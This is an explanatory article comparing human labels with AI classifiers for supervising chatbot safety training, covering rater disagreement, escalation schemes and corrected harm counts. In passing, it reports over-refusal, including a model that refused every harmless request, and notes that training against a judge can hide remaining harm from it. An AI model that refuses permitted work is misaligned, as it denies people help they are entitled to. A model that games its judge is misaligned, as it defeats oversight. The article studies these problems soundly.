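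A larger test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations gave a similar result. Llama Guard 2 classified 1.2% of the human-trained model's responses as unsafe, compared with 4.8% for the rule-trained model and 14.3% for the model without safety training. So the model trained on human ratings was safer but less useful than the rule-trained one.

Part of the over-refusal came from how Mu and colleagues collected the human data. Their first model trained on that data refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the rated sets for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model's training data contained about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety data made up just 1% of the training set, but the imbalance was still enough to cause over-refusal. Mu and colleagues fixed this by inserting refusals by hand as bad examples, and the table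 uses the repaired version as its baseline. Better-balanced human data might have closed more of the gap.

The two kinds of supervision can also be combined. On a smaller model, adding the rules to the human-trained reward model raised the share of harmless requests answered from 75.3% to 91.7%, but lowered the share of safe responses from 99.3% to 96.2%. (The paper's table of raw results appears to swap these two column headings.) When the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 responses, to match the amount used for the rules, the F1 score fell from 85.7 to 81.5. The rules scored 94.1, so they made much better use of a small number of labels.

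### The same conversations, labelled twice

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google ran a more controlled comparison. They had a large PaLM 2 model judge the same pairs of responses that people had compared in Anthropic's harmlessness data, showing it each pair in both orders. They then trained one reward model on the human choices and another on PaLM 2's, and used each to train a separate copy of the same small chatbot.

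Human raters judged every response harmless or harmful. They rated 64% of the original model's responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on labels from PaLM 2. After correcting for response length, the rates for the two trained models were 78% and 91%, a slightly wider gap. The two models did equally well on helpfulness.

The reward model that agreed less with people produced the better chatbot. On held-out human choices about harm, the reward model trained on human labels was right 72.1% of the time and the one trained on PaLM 2's labels 69.7%. The model trained on human labels had an advantage because those labels came from the same source as the held-out choices. Anthropic's own check had also found the human labels noisy. The experiment shows that a good language model can beat quick crowdsourced judgements, but it doesn't test the careful,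 policy-trained annotators that OpenAI used.

The harmless rate also can't show whether the safer chatbot simply refused more.

Training on AI labels can also help a model win more human comparisons while making fewer of its responses satisfactory. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports this result for basic AI feedback, which lowered the share of responses that people found satisfactory by 4.58%. On prompts with a correct answer, the AI labeller often chose the wrong one, so the reward model learned little about correctness. A hybrid method that made the AI labels more reliable on those prompts raised satisfaction by 2.08%.

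### Trials from 2025 and 2026

A search of more recent work found no study that trained the same chat model separately on verdicts from a current Llama Guard-style classifier and on fresh human labels. The closest test is in *Safe RLHF*, where a 2023 safety classifier did worse than a cost model trained on human labels and rankings.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labels Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. It compares training on these labels with training on 50,000 of the original human labels. Four annotators made 250 comparisons for each pairing. With DPO, the probe's labels did worse than the human labels but clearly better than random ones. With IPO, a variant of DPO, they did better than both. The annotators chose the response that was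 better overall, so the results are weak evidence about harm in particular.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) compare two automated labellers but include no human-trained model. In their method, a language model only fills in ten attributes, such as the topic, whether the user wants actionable steps and whether the response refuses. Eight fixed rules then turn these attributes into a verdict on harm. For example, a refusal counts as justified if the topic is sensitive and the user asked how to do something.

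Anyone can trace a rule-based label back to the attributes behind it, which is impossible with a classifier's bare "unsafe". Training on 465 pairs had a small effect on a model's behaviour. It refused 40.8% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, down from 45.2%, and 85.0% of toxic prompts, down from 86.1%. The attributes can still be wrong, and the rules don't check whether a substantive answer on a sensitive topic is a safe alternative or a set of harmful instructions.

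Human labels still seem to improve the classifiers. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected human labels for prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. Training a classifier on these instead of the original WildGuard labels for the same prompts raised its F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding human descriptions of the user's intent raised it to 0.822. These gains are modest, and they concern the classifier, not a chatbot trained with it.

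### How good is the human standard?

Comparisons like these treat human judgement as the right answer, but people often disagree about harm. The most detailed evidence is in Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), *DICES Dataset*, from Google Research and two universities. They had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" marked a conversation as unsafe.

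The researchers discarded 19 of the raters (15%) for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. At the median pace of about two minutes per conversation, the task takes nearly twelve hours, so tiredness may have contributed to the low-quality work. The remaining 104 raters judged conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were otherwise unsure.

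Google's safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of cases. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%. Of the 350 conversations, a classifier trained on the majority's labels would therefore learn to pass about 105 that the experts would flag. A classifier trained on either set of labels could be described as agreeing with people.

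Most projects use three to five raters for each item, so the labels depend partly on chance. Suppose 40% of people would call a response unsafe. A majority of three random raters will call it unsafe about 35% of the time, and a majority of five about 32%. With 104 raters, the chance falls below 2%. The larger panel's majority label is stable, but it doesn't show that 40% of people would object.

Raters' backgrounds also affect their ratings, in complicated ways. In Aroyo and colleagues' data, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did by one measure of agreement, but by two other measures White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, found that women gave higher average harm scores than men. One suggested reason is that women and non-White annotators were more sensitive to harm in the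 kinds of image that more often depicted them. If so, a developer who hires a different mix of annotators will get a different standard of harm even if the policy stays the same.

Unclear instructions cause other errors. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators preferred responses to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election content, found that some crowdworkers marked everything true or everything false until the researchers introduced screening.

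Developers could at least report how much their labellers disagree, but most of the major RLHF papers left agreement statistics out of their methods sections, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

### What a classifier adds when people disagree

A classifier applies the same standard every time, without tiring. It can also learn the general pattern in thousands of labels, which smooths out random mistakes and can make it more reliable than any one labeller. This may partly explain why PaLM 2's labels worked better than the crowdworkers'.

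Language models agree with one another more than people do. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of examples from the BeaverTails safety dataset, and cites earlier work in which human annotators disagreed more. But agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct when models make the same mistakes, as harm judges often do.

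A classifier can't settle a disagreement about values. If people are evenly split on whether a chatbot should explain the risks of mixing two recreational drugs or refuse, the classifier's policy and training labels determine which view its judgments follow.

How accurate a judge appears can also depend on whose labels it is compared with. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model labelled the same 1,050 prompts and responses. The first person marked 161 as harmful, the second 103 and the model 163. The model agreed with the first person more than the two people agreed with each other. Its precision can't exceed 63% against the second person's labels, because at least 60 of its 163 flags must be false alarms, but it could be as high as 99% against the first person's.

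A harm score of 0.4 from a classifier might mean that 40% of people would object to the response, or that the classifier is 40% sure the response breaks a rule. A classifier trained on majority votes learns to give a response a low harm score even if two in five raters objected. Training on the share of raters who objected would preserve the disagreement, but it requires many raters for each example, as in the DICES dataset. A developer could then give controversial responses a middling reward, or train the model being aligned to handle those subjects more carefully.

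### Sending uncertain cases to people

If human labels are expensive, it makes sense to use them on the cases where the judge is least confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) do this with a statistical guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*. Their system starts with a cheap judge and accepts its verdict if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge, and if even the strongest isn't confident enough, the system gives no verdict and leaves the case to people.

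The guarantee comes from the procedure for choosing the threshold, which uses about 500 human-labelled examples. The procedure starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step, it checks how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human labels and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It stops before that limit exceeds the developer's target.

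Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, with 90% confidence. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 examples and is wrong on 12, or 6%. The upper confidence limit is about 9%, so the threshold can go lower. At a lower threshold, the judge accepts 300 examples and is wrong on 27, or 9%. The upper limit is then 11.5%, which is too high even though the observed rate is under 10%.

The method needs a good measure of confidence, and the judge's own probability was much too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge several times, each time with a few examples of a different annotator's choices, and average the answers. If these simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. With GPT-4 as the judge, this cut the calibration error on one dataset from 21.7% to 9.5%.

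On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the full system gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of repeated trials. It needed GPT-4 for only 17.5% of its verdicts. People also agreed less on the pairs it left out. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the others, so a single person's opinion on an escalated pair isn't very reliable either.

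Having people review the omitted responses would still be too slow for online training. If 36.8% of the responses were omitted in a run of 76,800, people would have to review about 28,000, which would take nine to fourteen weeks at the *Skywork-Reward-V2* pace. The method is better suited to building a fixed training set or checking a finished model.

A bigger problem with applying it to harm is that the guarantee covers only overall agreement. If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe easily meets a 90% target. A developer would need a separate guarantee for missed harm. But 500 random examples would contain only about ten harmful ones, far too few to set a useful limit on the rate of missed harm. The developer would have to collect harmful examples deliberately.

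Escalation also doesn't catch confident mistakes, such as the confident misses in the Jev study, so people should also review a small random sample of the confident "safe" verdicts.

### Correcting the count

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how many responses are harmful, not which ones. The developer can then correct a classifier's count using a small human-labelled sample and a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

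A classifier's flags are a mixture of harm it caught and false alarms:

share flagged = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Specificity is the share of harmless text that the classifier passes. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 6% of a model's responses. On a human-labelled sample, it caught 89% of the harmful responses and passed 98% of the harmless ones. The estimated share of responses that are harmful is (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.89 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.87, or about 4.6%. In 10,000 responses, about 460 would be harmful, and the classifier would catch 409 of them. It would also flag 191 of the 9,540 harmless ones, for a total of 600 flags.

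The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the classifier really passes 95% of harmless text instead of 98%, the true rate is only 1.2%. The number of labels used to estimate the 98% therefore matters. For a very large set of responses, if the classifier's recall is measured on 100 harmful examples and its specificity on 200 harmless ones, the 95% interval from Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula runs from 1.6% to 6.5%. With 2,000 harmless examples, it narrows to between 3.9% and 5.4%. When harm is rare, labelling more harmless text improves the estimate more than labelling more harmful text, and the paper describes a way to divide a labelling budget between the two.

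Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. The model labels a sample of posts, and the company checks the labels against the majority vote of three people. Labeling with the model costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times faster.

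Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected figure and apply the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the share flagged. They also measure the model's errors on samples drawn the same way as the posts it labels, because error rates from a convenient test set may not apply to those posts.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. If a judge catches 55% of harmful text and passes 55% of harmless text, the correction's denominator is only 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. The judges in *Coin Flip* were about this weak on flagged responses to attacks, where a correction would be most useful.

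The correction can also fail after a model has trained against the judge. The formula assumes that the classifier still catches 89% of harm, but training against it lowers that share. If the classifier flags nothing, the corrected estimate is zero, however much harm remains. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, makes the same point about a judge that reported no defects. Without independent human labels, a result of zero puts no limit on the true rate. A developer who wants to compare a model before and after training therefore needs a new human-labelled sample from the trained model.

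Even a perfect correction doesn't identify which response the training algorithm should penalise. It also assumes that the human labels are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed way of settling their disagreements, so two panels with different standards would produce two different "true" rates.

### What developers disclose

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train general-purpose models to be helpful and harmless mainly through human feedback, which human error and bias limit. Researchers are developing AI tools to help people evaluate difficult answers. The report calls these tools unreliable so far and finds no public information on how much developers use them to train the most advanced models.

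OpenAI's recent papers suggest that it uses language models to judge responses during training and people to judge them during evaluation. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes training a model to give the safest useful answer instead of simply refusing. According to Lyu and Rahmani, a prompted language model decides during this training whether a response follows the rules. For the evaluation, the paper reports that human reviewers saw anonymous responses side by side, rated the safety of each from 0 to 3 and ranked them for helpfulness and balance.

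Here, as with OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, people set or check the standard and a model applies it to most of the responses. Lambert expects human data to remain necessary even for evaluation, although far more of the feedback there already comes from AI. He also thinks it is still unclear which kind of feedback works better for which purpose.
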